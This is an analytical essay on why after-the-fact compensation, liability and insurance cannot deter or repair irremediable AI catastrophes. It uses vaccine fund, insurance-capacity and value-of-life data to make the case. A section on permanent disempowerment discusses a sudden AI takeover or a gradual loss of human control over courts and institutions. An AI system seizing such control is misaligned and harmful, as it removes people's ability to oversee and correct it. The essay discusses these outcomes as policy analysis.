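# Why compensation after the fact fails for irremediable AI catastrophes

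## How do compensation funds and liability work, and what do they take for granted?

When one person's activity injures another, the law can make the injurer pay. The victim may sue for damages, an insurer may pay on the injurer's behalf, or a compensation fund may pay instead, usually with money from a levy on an industry. All of these work ex post (after the harm has occurred) rather than ex ante (before it can occur). Some legal scholars want to extend them to artificial intelligence (AI). Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, identifies features of vaccine injury schemes and nuclear accident liability that an international AI compensation scheme could borrow. The harms Tran considers range from a chatbot falsely tying an Australian mayor to a bribery scandal to catastrophes that would exceed any single state's capacity to remedy. Even worse events might leave no functioning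 state at all. It is much less clear that paying after those events would achieve anything, and the answer depends on what the payment is for.

Making injurers pay compensates victims and gives potential injurers a reason to be careful. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of liability, treats these two purposes separately. One payment usually serves both, but sometimes the right amount for compensation is too low for deterrence. Shavell's example is the death of a child. Courts tend to base damages for death on lost earnings, which for a child lie many years off, so the award is low. That amount may be about right as insurance, because the death does not usually leave the family needing more money, but it is inadequate as a deterrent. Shavell proposes that the injurer also pay a fine to the state, so that the injurer bears the whole cost while the family receives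 only what sensible insurance would have paid.

So a payment can deter even if the victim never receives it. Deterrence also justifies most of the expense of lawsuits. Shavell cites estimates that administrative costs are a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, and in his model a suit is pure waste if it makes nobody more careful.

### Care and activity

Economists divide an injurer's choices into care, which is how cautiously it does something, and activity, which is how much of it it does.

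Suppose a firm stores a dangerous chemical (the numbers are invented). A leak would cost the neighbours $1 million, and without precautions there is a 5% chance of one each year. A better valve costs $10,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%. A second valve costs another $15,000 a year and cuts it to 0.5%. The first valve lowers the expected annual harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) from $50,000 to $10,000, so it saves $40,000 for $10,000. The second saves only another $5,000 for $15,000. Someone who owned both the plant and the neighbouring houses would buy the first valve and skip the second. A firm that expects to pay for every leak in full will do the same, because the neighbours' losses have become its own costs.

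Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants the same effect on AI companies. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says they should be as cautious as if they owned the world and would lose all its value by destroying it.

The firm chooses the valve before any harm occurs and pays only afterward, so liability can affect that choice only if the firm expects to have to pay.

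Courts have two main rules for deciding when the firm pays. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. If the court sets the right standard of care, both rules lead the firm to install the first valve, since under negligence doing so frees it from liability. But the rules can differ in whether they lead the firm to keep operating. Suppose the plant earns $15,000 a year before the cost of valves and leaks. Under negligence, the firm spends $10,000 on the valve, owes nothing for the leaks that still happen, and keeps operating for a profit of $5,000. The neighbours bear $10,000 a year in expected harm, so the plant causes a net loss of $5,000 overall. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for that harm too, so it closes the plant. Shavell, who first published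 this result in 1980, notes that the problem with negligence grows with the harm that remains after reasonable precautions. In practice, courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

A court also needs less information to apply strict liability. Under negligence, it has to work out what the right precautions were and whether the firm took them, while under strict liability it only has to measure the damage. Weil relies on this advantage. He told AXRP that even the leading labs do not know how to build safe systems, so he would rather make the companies responsible for finding out than depend on a procedure written by the government. He would treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, a legal category that carries strict liability. But before a court can measure the damage, the state must, in Shavell's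 words, "allow harm to occur", which is tolerable for leaks and car crashes.

Liability can still give firms a reason to take care when they are insured. An insurer that can observe care will charge careful firms less, so the lower premium replaces the threat of damages as the incentive. Where the insurer cannot observe care, Shavell expects firms to end up with only partial cover, which leaves them with a reason to avoid the accident.

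### A fund in working order

The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program is an example of a compensation fund that has everything it needs in place. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, traces the fund to a wave of lawsuits in the late 1970s and 1980s. As legal costs rose, some manufacturers left the vaccine market and the rest raised their prices. Congress responded in 1986 with a scheme that pays injured people whether or not anyone was at fault.

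The money comes from an excise tax of $0.75 per dose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). Rizek's *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (2025) explains that each disease a vaccine prevents counts as one dose, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed $2.25.

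Someone who believes one of the 16 covered vaccines injured them files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and one of eight special masters, who function much like judges, decides the case. An official table lists injuries known to follow each vaccine and the period in which they must appear. If the injury matches the table, the law presumes the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the petitioner has to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. An award covers medical care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. For a death, the estate receives a flat $250,000. The special masters may not award punitive damages, which go beyond the harm the petitioner suffered. A petitioner who accepts the award gives up the right to sue the manufacturer. One who rejects it may go to court, though the statute generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects.

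HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), from the federal agency that administers the programme, counts 30,096 petitions between 1988 and 1 August 2026. Of the 26,670 that have been decided, 13,310 ended in compensation. Total outlays are about $5.7 billion, including roughly $650 million in lawyers' fees and costs. In fiscal year 2025 the fund paid 1,037 awards worth $143 million, an average of about $138,000. A petition takes two to three years. A small tax can cover the injuries because they are rare. For petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, HRSA reports 11,050 compensated cases against 5.65 billion doses distributed, or about two per million. At the end of September 2025 the fund held $4.66 billion, and according to KFF it had earned more that year from interest ($169 million) than from the tax ($131 million).

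The vaccine fund compensates people reasonably well, apart from delays, but it does very little to deter harm. Congress seems to have wanted it that way, since the worry in 1986 was that too few companies would go on making vaccines. A manufacturer pays the same $0.75 tax however safe its vaccine is, so the tax can slightly reduce sales by raising the price, but it gives the manufacturer no reason to take more care. Pressure to make vaccines safer has to come from the regulators who approve them and the narrow set of lawsuits that the statute still permits. Anyone who proposes an AI compensation fund on this model should be clear that they are copying a way to compensate victims and not a deterrent.

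The fund also stays solvent only as long as future claims resemble past ones. Claims can be paid only from the trust fund, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26 Internal Revenue Code*, a summary of the tax statute. Washington Examiner's *VICP works. That's why trial lawyers want to destroy it*, an opinion piece against adding autism to the list of injuries, cites an estimate of nearly $100 billion in new awards, which is more than twenty times what the fund holds. The piece argues for one side and the estimate may be far off, but a fixed pool could still run out if claims were much larger than before.

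Cleanup funds apply the same idea to damaged places. Under Superfund, the US programme for toxic waste sites, the Environmental Protection Agency makes the polluters it can find pay for the cleanup. Otherwise, it uses a trust fund financed partly by taxes on the chemical and petroleum industries.

### Four conditions

The vaccine programme depends on three unstated assumptions. The first is that someone is left to claim, either the injured person or their estate. The second is that someone is able to pay, in this case a fund with billions in the bank. The third is that money can repair the damage, or at least ease it, by buying medical care and replacing wages.

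Compensation also depends on a fourth condition that discussions of liability often leave out: a court or agency that can enforce payment. The special masters have salaries, a building and the backing of a government whose orders the Treasury obeys. Without some equivalent, even a claimant with a perfect case against a rich defendant gets nothing.

Weil has a similar list of harms that he calls "practically non-compensable." In the AXRP interview, he names extinction, harms disruptive enough to stop the legal system from functioning, and harms too large for any company or insurance policy to cover, such as a million deaths.

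The condition about repair is harder to apply to deaths, because money never repairs one. In theory, compensatory damages leave the victim indifferent between being injured with the money and not being injured at all, which no sum can do for someone who has died. To decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, regulators use the value of a statistical life, a figure derived from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is about the figure used in US regulation. That figure is not meant to be a sum anyone would accept in exchange for being killed, and it is forty times the vaccine programme's death award. The gap is less odd than it looks, because the award is a payment to the dead person's estate rather than a guide to how much to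 spend on safety.

Compensation needs all four conditions. Deterrence needs a payer and an enforcer, but it can work without a surviving victim or a loss that money can repair, as long as the injurer expects somebody, perhaps the state, to collect a large enough sum.

### The argument step by step

The conditions are hardest to meet in three outcomes. Extinction means no humans are left alive. Permanent disempowerment means humans survive but permanently lose the power to direct their institutions and their future. Civilizational collapse means states, markets and courts break down over most of the world, but some people survive and civilization may later recover. A catastrophe is irremediable if no payment afterwards can restore what was lost. Extinction, permanent disempowerment, and collapse without recovery all meet this definition.

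In its strong form, the argument against relying on after-the-fact payment for such catastrophes goes like this:

1. Payment after the harm compensates victims and deters injurers only if someone is left to claim, a court or agency can enforce the claim, someone is able to pay it, and money can repair the damage.
2. An irremediable catastrophe caused by AI leaves nobody able to claim, to enforce or to pay.
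3. No sum of money could make good the loss anyway.
4. A developer that foresees this gains no reason for caution from a payment that falls due only after the catastrophe.
5. Heavy damages for smaller accidents cannot replace the missing penalty.
6. A charge that the developer pays in full beforehand does deter, because it needs none of the conditions in step 1.
7. Rules, fines for unsafe conduct, licences and bans cannot supply the deterrent instead.
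8. Therefore only charges paid fully in advance can deter developers from risking an irremediable catastrophe.

Step 1 is too strong because it treats deterrence and repair as the same job. Shavell's fine would deter without repairing anything. A defender can fix this by limiting the claim about deterrence to the enforcer and the payer, and the rest of the argument still holds.

Someone can accept every step up to the fourth and still reject the conclusion, as Weil more or less does. He agrees that nobody can sue over extinction, but he thinks that punitive damages in cases that could have gone much worse would make companies pay for the risk while courts still exist. Shavell, writing about ordinary injurers who cannot pay for the harm they do, lists safety regulation and the threat of prison as remedies alongside corrective taxes (taxes equal to the expected harm). He holds that any of the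 main methods of controlling risk could be the best one, depending on the context. The strong form of the argument therefore depends mostly on the word "only".

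## Who would be left to claim, to judge and to pay?

The second step of the argument is that an irremediable catastrophe leaves nobody able to claim compensation, enforce a claim or pay one. This is true of some catastrophes but only partly true of others. We can see where each condition fails by starting with losses that companies already pay for and considering progressively worse ones. A loss that consists mainly of deaths can be roughly priced using the $10 million value of a statistical life.

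### Losses that insurers cover today

Suppose an AI agent puts a bug into a client's software and the client loses $3 million. The client can sue, the courts are open, and the developer probably has insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes two main types of policy. Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay for financial losses from a negligently built product, and general liability insurance may pay when an AI agent in a physical machine injures someone or damages property. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from chatbots that invent facts or developers that infringe copyright.

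However, these policies are small, and they usually limit what the insurer will pay for any single error. If a company with a $5 million limit leaks the data of 100,000 customers and 50 lawsuits follow, the insurer owes at most $5 million for all 50. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is in policies that neither include nor exclude it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal article. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, does sell a policy written for errors by AI models, but its limit of up to $50 million would cover only five deaths at $10 million a life.

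A developer can use its own money to pay claims that exceed its insurance cover. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for the lawsuits it faces, and adds that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement. Compensation works in this case because the claimants are alive, the courts can enforce the settlement and the company has the money.

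### The top of the insurance market

Some companies can buy far more than $50 million of cover for older and better understood risks. In his April 2024 interview with AXRP, Weil said that policies reach at most around $10 billion. In December 2025, Trout found that the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions. A few companies hold several, so their total cover is in the low tens of billions but "certainly no greater than $20 billion." These rough estimates are broadly consistent and correspond to between 1,000 and 2,000 deaths.

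The industry as a whole holds more than that. Trout puts the surplus of all US property and casualty insurers (what they own minus what they owe) at about $1.1 trillion. But that surplus also has to cover claims on houses, cars and everything else they insure. Trout divides annual premiums of about $0.9 trillion by a typical price of 2% to 3% of the sum insured, and estimates that US insurers have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover in total. They can promise roughly 30 to 40 times what they hold because the houses they insure do not all burn down in the same year.

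AI might undermine that assumption. If thousands of companies rely on one model, a single fault could produce claims from all of them at once. Insurers call this accumulation, and RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI could cause it across different types of insurance. The RAND researchers also reviewed AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. Most of the incidents involved misinformation, and most of the lawsuits were intellectual property disputes. The researchers expect that very large simultaneous losses could happen, but they have not observed any.

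Anthropic gives a similar warning in the registration statement for its planned share sale in 2026, writing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in the National Law Review. Because companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly so that investors can't later sue them for leaving one out, the warning shouldn't be read as a forecast. Still, insurers seem to agree. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

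Existing insurance might also pay nothing after a catastrophic AI accident. Trout thinks current policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Such an accident could easily involve one of these.

Weil hopes the market can grow. In the paper behind his proposal, he assumed that losses up to $1 trillion were insurable, a hundred times the ceiling he gave on AXRP. A single loss of $1 trillion would use up nearly the whole surplus of the US property and casualty industry. He told AXRP that he would now start with a low ceiling and raise it whenever a developer showed that it could buy more coverage, such as a $100 billion policy. This seems safer, since nobody has yet sold a policy that large.

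### Which companies could pay without insurance?

A developer that uses up its insurance may still have plenty of money. Trout asks which developers could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value near or above $1 trillion.

The start-ups looked much weaker. When Trout collected their finances in mid-2025, Mistral had annualized revenue of about $30 million, Cohere about $100 million and Anthropic about $2 billion. Most of their assets were software, reputation and the knowledge of employees who could leave, all of which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Trout concludes that a $20 billion liability would probably have bankrupted most of them and left victims with only part of what they were owed. He is unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic,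 because their investors might have rescued them or tried to get out. He rates xAI as safer, partly because Elon Musk backs it, but Musk would have to choose to help, since shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's debts.

These figures are already old for such a fast-growing industry. By October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the biggest developers had enough money to cover many liabilities, though a major incident could still overwhelm them. Whether an AI company can pay for the harm it does therefore depends on the company and on the size of the harm.

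People often misjudge how large a disaster would bankrupt a major AI company. Trout's figures suggest that Meta or Google could survive paying for an AI disaster on the scale of the World Trade Center attacks, though a commenter on Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggested that one could wipe out either company. The attacks killed about 3,000 people, which comes to $30 billion at $10 million per death, and property damage would add tens of billions more. At the same rate, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion. That exceeds either company's net assets, and a company could hardly raise its full market value in cash just after causing such a disaster.

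### A million deaths

At a million deaths, an example Weil uses again in an essay for Noema, the bill is about $10 trillion.

There would still be claimants, because every person who died has an estate and most have relatives. Courts would also survive, although under enormous strain. The vaccine programme, with eight special masters, paid 1,037 awards in fiscal year 2025, and at that pace a million awards would take more than 950 years. Judges can group similar claims and Congress can add judges, so the actual delay would be much shorter. But speed could matter a great deal if the defendant is a company with very powerful AI. Another commenter on Weil's post worried that the developer might gain "control of the future" before the courts could finish such a case.

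The payer is the weakest part. Suppose the developer could raise $300 billion by selling everything it has (an invented figure), enough to cover 3% of the damages. Divided among a million estates, that is $300,000 each, slightly more than the flat $250,000 the vaccine programme pays for a death. The families would receive a payment that is normal under other compensation schemes, but the company would leave 97% of the damages unpaid. How insolvent a company is therefore depends on how the law values a life. Weil notes that courts award less for a death than regulators would spend to prevent one, largely because damages leave out what life was worth to the person who died. At the vaccine programme's rate, a million deaths would cost only $250 billion, and one of the largest developers might be able to pay in full.

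Victims may be able to collect more money by suing more companies. Often one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third sells it. Most US states apply joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole judgment from any company responsible for the harm. That company can then seek the others' shares from them. This helps when the company most at fault is poor and another is rich. But when a reader proposed it as a solution, Weil replied that it would raise the largest harm companies could pay for by less than a factor of ten. His $10 billion ceiling would rise to less than $100 billion, and even a $1 trillion ceiling would rise to less than $10 trillion, which is too little to compensate for a million deaths. He added that joint liability "doesn't do much good" if nobody is alive to sue or the courts have stopped working.

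### Governments as payers

A state can pay far more than any company. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the US government already reinsures terrorism cover and indemnifies nuclear operators, and that no government can credibly promise to abandon the victims of a major disaster. A government is therefore exposed to the cost whether or not it has formally agreed to pay. According to the Hindustan Times article, some industry officials have asked for the same government backing for AI liability.

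Government compensation might work for a million deaths. The ten trillion dollars needed is roughly a third of what the US economy produces in a year, and a government could borrow it and repay the debt over decades. The money would then come from taxpayers, including the bereaved, and the developer would pay only what it had left. If most of the victims lived abroad, it is far from obvious that American taxpayers would agree to pay.

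*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) recommends a layered scheme. Developers would have to insure themselves up to a cap well above what they could pay on their own, and the state would deal with losses too large for insurers. Trout observes that the liable party's solvency limits liability anyway, so a legal cap of this sort can increase the amount victims receive. The nuclear industry has such a regime, and it is a sensible way to handle very large accidents, but each layer only raises the limit on the losses that can be compensated.

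The amount a state can pay also falls as the disaster grows, because fewer taxpayers survive. Full compensation becomes impossible long before there are no people left to claim it or courts to award it. If AI killed a tenth of the US population, about 34 million people, compensation at $10 million each would total $340 trillion. That is more than ten years of national output at its previous level, and output would by then be a good deal lower. No government could pay that, though it might still function well enough to run courts and distribute food.

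### After a collapse

EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Civilizational collapse* counts a drastic worldwide fall in either population or social complexity as collapse. A collapse could therefore leave most people alive without working governments or markets, or kill most people while a few countries kept functioning.

The damage would probably be uneven. Luisa Rodriguez, who has spent years researching this question, thinks many catastrophes would leave some regions largely unharmed (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). A court in one of those regions might still be able to seize a local data centre and sell it for the benefit of local survivors. So collapse does not necessarily remove every claimant, court and asset.

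An AI developer would be a poor defendant, though. Its most valuable possessions would be its models, its reputation and its expected profits, which all depend on having customers. A judgment in dollars would be worth only what dollars could still buy. Land, tools and stored food would keep their value, but AI companies own little of these compared with what they would owe. Someone in another region would also have no practical way to bring a claim.

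Compensation could resume if civilization recovered. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez is fairly optimistic about survival and estimates that as few as 300 people might be enough to restore the population eventually. The interview draws on a series of articles she wrote, one of which asks only whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction. She calls that question a first step and leaves aside whether survivors might remain stuck at a low level of technology. A population can recover without rebuilding industry, so 300 survivors may not be enough to restore civilization. An AI catastrophe may also be harder to recover from than an asteroid strike, because dust eventually settles but a hostile AI system might still be operating while people tried to rebuild.

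*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models recovery from a collapse using a recovery fraction (the share of knowledge, technology and resources that survives) and a recovery delay (the time rebuilding takes). Preparation can increase the fraction and shorten the delay. One proposal is to store "recovery kits" of essential knowledge about farming, medicine, materials and power. The Svalbard seed vault in Norway already holds more than a million samples that survivors could use to restart agriculture. The paper describes recovery kits as a form of insurance, though they store useful things rather than money.

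Even a successful recovery might come too late for compensation. Suppose half of all knowledge and equipment survives but rebuilding takes 150 years (both numbers are invented). The victims and everyone who ran the company would be long dead. To compensate the victims' descendants, a new court would have to enforce a debt that a defunct company had incurred under a vanished legal system. It could do so only if someone had kept the records and the company's property had a traceable owner.

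Survivors might not know for generations whether their collapse was irremediable. For recovery, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, require only that people keep or regain the capacity for a viable future, which does not have to mean rebuilding today's institutions.

### When people survive but cannot use the law

After permanent disempowerment, there might be a great deal of money and no way for people to make anyone hand it over. This is almost the opposite of the situation after a million deaths, when the courts could order the developer to pay but it could not afford to.

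A sudden AI takeover could cause this, and so could a slower process. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. Companies want customers, who have money to spend mainly because they work. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to staff the army, the police and the courts. If AI comes to do all this more cheaply, companies and governments could carry on with much less reason to care what people want. The paper's closest existing example is the oil state, whose rulers can neglect citizens more easily because the state's revenue comes from oil.

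People might try to use the law to protect themselves. But the companies replacing them could spend their growing profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and countries that refused to automate might fall behind those that did. Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures could reinforce one another until people permanently lost their influence, without any AI system planning it.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may remain wealthy, through investments or a basic income, while their share of economic and political power shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues consider extinction a plausible eventual result.

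The courts might stay open throughout. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do more of the drafting and interpreting of laws, and perhaps to decide cases. The law may then become too complicated for people to use without help from AI. At the extreme, they might not be able to understand the rules they live under at all. A person with a grievance would then depend on AI systems to explain the law, argue the case, decide it and enforce the result.

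Such courts could still handle ordinary disputes, just as courts in dictatorships settle plenty of traffic accidents and unpaid bills. But people could not obtain a judgment that took power away from whoever controlled the police and the courts. This is partly true by definition. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only once people have lost both their influence over the future and any realistic means of getting it back, and a court that could order the return of that influence would be one of those means. People might still receive money, but they would depend on whoever paid it and could do nothing if it stopped.

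A gradual loss of power is also difficult to sue over beforehand. No single accident causes it, and the companies, governments and customers may each have done something legal and even sensible. Weil acknowledges a related limit of liability in a post for LawAI. If a lab publishes details of its model, rivals may catch up, which pushes the leading labs to hurry and take less care. Weil thinks it would be wrong to hold the lab that published liable for everything that follows, because its contribution is too indirect. Claimants would therefore struggle to name a defendant or prove a loss while courts still answer to people, and by the time the loss was obvious, no court would be able to act on it.

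Kulveit and colleagues base their account on incentives and historical comparisons, and nobody has observed the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds omissions in the mechanisms of their scenario and of another gradual one. But the point about courts doesn't depend on how fast people lose control, because a sudden takeover would also remove their control of the courts, with less warning.

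### Extinction

Extinction would leave no surviving victims or heirs to claim compensation, no judges or officials to award it, and no government to pay if the company were insolvent. One reason for a government to collect money from an industry in advance is to reduce its own bill after a disaster. Trout, who proposes a government insurance programme, notes in a footnote that this reason does not apply to existential risks, because governments are "also judgment-proof" against them.

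Some property could outlast its owners. Data centres might keep running, and AI systems might control factories or whole supply chains. But those systems could not pay compensation if no one were left to receive it.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humanity might lose the ability to reproduce, and so be heading for extinction, while many people were still alive. During those last decades, a court could in principle order the responsible company to support the survivors. They also stress that extinction is harder to bring about than collapse, because people live in many places and some would adapt. Extinction is less likely or slower for these reasons, but it would still leave nobody to collect damages.

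### Where the second step holds

The second step of the argument is therefore right about extinction but overstated for the other irremediable outcomes. After disempowerment, people can complain and wealth exists, but no court will enforce their claim. After an unrecoverable collapse, a few local courts and some assets may remain. The argument can survive this correction, because compensation fails if any one of its conditions is missing. A more accurate version would be that every irremediable catastrophe removes at least one of these conditions, but only extinction removes them all.

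The correction also covers disasters that are not irremediable. A million deaths would leave humanity and its courts intact, but the developer would still pay only a small part of the cost.

| Loss | Claimants | Courts able to enforce | Payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 million | Yes | Yes | Usually an insurer or the developer |
| $10–20 billion (1,000–2,000 deaths) | Yes | Yes | The largest developers, with or without insurance; many start-ups could not pay |
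| $10 trillion (a million deaths) | Estates and relatives | Yes, but overloaded | Developers for a small fraction; a rich state might cover the rest over decades |
| Civilizational collapse | Survivors | In a few regions at most | Local assets, worth little compared with the loss |
| Permanent disempowerment | Yes | None that people can use for this claim | Possibly very wealthy, but nobody can make them pay |
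| Extinction | None | None | None |

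## Can money make good the loss?

Suppose the developer survived the catastrophe with unlimited funds and a court could order it to pay. The court would then have to work out how much money would make the victims whole. The political philosopher Robert Nozick defines this standard precisely in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A payment fully compensates someone for an act if it leaves them no worse off than they would have been had the act never happened. If a driver wrecks your $20,000 car, $20,000 plus a few weeks of taxi fares would probably compensate you fully.

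Compensation is measured against the life the victim would have had without the harm, and that baseline is hard to set even in ordinary cases. Nozick asks whether a victim whose position was already getting worse should be restored to where they were or to where they were heading, and he leaves the question open. After decades of gradual disempowerment, it would be very hard to say how much power people would otherwise have kept.

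### Replacing a thing or offering something else

A payment can meet the standard in two ways, which the philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes in "Theories of Compensation" (1989), reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the ends they already had, as an artificial leg does for someone who has lost a leg. Ends-displacing compensation gives them something else to enjoy. Goodin's example is a Mediterranean cruise for someone who has been bereaved. The cruise might in principle leave a widow as well off as before, but she would be well off in a different way.

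Many economists would say that if she really is indifferent between the two lives, it doesn't matter which one she gets. Goodin answers that nobody asked her. If someone sells your house without permission, they have wronged you even if they got an excellent price that you would have accepted. He accepts that irreplaceable things can have a price, since painters sell one-off pictures, but those painters choose to sell them.

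The Roskill Commission, which studied plans for a third London airport, asked residents what price would be just enough to compensate them for moving. Eight percent said no price would be. Goodin thinks these people would probably have agreed that £5 million would make them better off in some sense, but he takes them to have meant that money could not replace things such as lost friends. He concludes that the government could not tell these residents that being paid left them no grounds for complaint, but he doesn't conclude that the airport should never be built.

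Goodin concludes that prevention is better than compensation when something irreplaceable is at stake. He still wants victims to receive whatever help money can provide afterwards. By the same reasoning, families should be paid after an AI disaster that killed a million people, but the developer's ability to pay would not justify having taken the risk.

### Insuring what cannot be replaced

Goodin also tells of a stolen Constable painting worth £100,000 that its owners had insured for only £2,000. The vicar explained that they had never meant to sell it and could never replace it, so there was no point in insuring it for its full value.

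Economic theory supports the vicar. *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) studies goods with no equivalent on the market, such as family snapshots, good health or the life of a spouse. It assumes that people value these goods more as they get richer, and that insurers charge premiums equal to the expected payout. On those terms, a cautious person would fully insure a replaceable good but buy less than full cover for an irreplaceable one.

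Insurance moves money from the future in which you keep the thing to the future in which you lose it. That is worth doing if an extra dollar would be more useful to you after the loss. If your house burns down, money becomes more useful to you because you have to rebuild. Losing a snapshot makes you sadder but may not make money any more useful.

One of Cook and Graham's worked examples, which uses invented dollar figures, shows how widely the values placed on the same loss can differ. A man with $100,000 might lose his hearing, which would not affect his earnings or expenses. He would pay up to $50,000 to avoid certain deafness, but if he did go deaf, he would need $100,000 to be as happy as before. In this example an extra dollar is equally useful to him whether or not he can hear, so he buys no insurance, even at a fair price. He would still pay about $690 to reduce his risk of deafness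 by one percentage point, which values his hearing at about $69,000.

So the right insurance payout is zero, full compensation is $100,000, and $69,000 is the figure to use when deciding how much to spend on prevention. Cook and Graham argue that awarding full compensation for such losses is inefficient, because it buys victims more insurance than they would have wanted and pushes companies to spend more on safety than the people at risk think it is worth. Full compensation for death may be infinite, but the amount a person would pay to reduce the risk slightly is still finite. It is therefore possible to put a price on preventing an injury even when no payment could compensate for it.

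### A single death

The problem arises even when one person dies. At common law, neither the dead person's estate nor the family could recover anything for a wrongful death. Posner and Sunstein's *Dollars and Death* (2004) describes how American states changed this by statute in the nineteenth century. Wrongful-death statutes let dependents claim for lost support, and survival statutes let the estate claim for losses the victim suffered before dying, such as medical bills. Many courts also award damages for the victim's pain and for the family's distress and loss of companionship.

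Most states still don't count the life's worth to the person who died in damages, an omission that Weil criticised on AXRP. The usual reason is that only a living person can recover for lost enjoyment of life, as a federal appeals court said in *Broome v. Antlers' Hunting Club* (1979), one of the rulings in *Legal Decisions Involving Hedonic Damages*. Smith Economics' *Hedonic Damages in Personal Injury and Wrongful Death Litigation* lists Georgia, Connecticut and Mississippi as exceptions, though it may be out of date.

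The fund that Congress set up after the September 11 attacks largely followed the same approach. According to Posner and Sunstein, it paid 2,878 families an average of about $2.1 million. Awards ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million, mainly because the victims' expected wages differed. For nonfinancial losses, each family received $250,000, plus $100,000 for a surviving spouse and $100,000 for each child. At the time, the Environmental Protection Agency valued preventing a death at about $6 million. Posner and Sunstein want courts to count the dead person's own loss, and estimate that their proposals would at least double the average award.

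Adding the dead person's own loss to damages might not compensate anybody. Michael Pressman, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, grants that leaving it out may be no mistake if damages are meant to repair the past, since the dead arguably cannot be compensated. His objection is that leaving it out makes activities that kill people too cheap. Goodin quotes a tort law principle, concerned with deterrence rather than repair, that it should not be cheaper to kill than to maim. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers a similar change to death damages as a way of making AI developers more careful.

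### What the value of a statistical life measures

The value regulators put on a life is a price for small risks of death, so it can't stand in for the payment a dead person never receives. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying would not necessarily accept $5 million to take a 50% chance of dying.

In Cook and Graham's model, the price of each extra unit of risk rises as the total risk grows. If no sum would persuade someone to accept certain death, the price rises without limit as death becomes certain. Cook and Graham cite an exception from the economist E. J. Mishan, in which a man whose family was close to starving might sacrifice himself for a finite sum. For most people, $10 million is the price when the total risk is low, which makes it a sensible guide to spending on guard rails.

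As Posner and Sunstein point out, the regulators' figure also leaves out the losses of the dead person's dependents. And when people decide what to pay for a safer car, they are presumably thinking about a death that their children, their country and their work would survive. Extinction would end these too. Multiplying $10 million by eight billion therefore gives a very rough figure for the harm, which may still be useful for setting incentives, but it is not a sum that would make humanity whole.

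### People who are never born

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, another thousand years would bring 130 billion people, about sixteen times the number alive now. Weil told AXRP that he wants developers to feel the loss of "all future civilization" as well as the loss of the eight billion people alive today.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss to anyone when people are never born. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody who exists at some point, so someone who is never born is deprived of nothing and has no claim. On a total view, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, the absence of these people could easily be the largest part of the catastrophe.

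Compensation fails for people who never exist, on both a person-affecting view and a total view. Nozick's test compares how well off a person is with how well off they would otherwise have been, and a person who never exists isn't well off or badly off. On a person-affecting view, there is therefore nothing to compensate, while on a total view the loss is enormous but there is nobody to receive the payment.

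A collapse or a permanent loss of power would change who met whom and when they had children, so most people born a few generations later would never have existed without it. They could have miserable lives and still not be worse off than they would otherwise have been. Yet it would be odd if the developer owed them nothing, so I think most people would agree that making victims whole is the wrong standard for harms that change who exists.

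### Lost self-government

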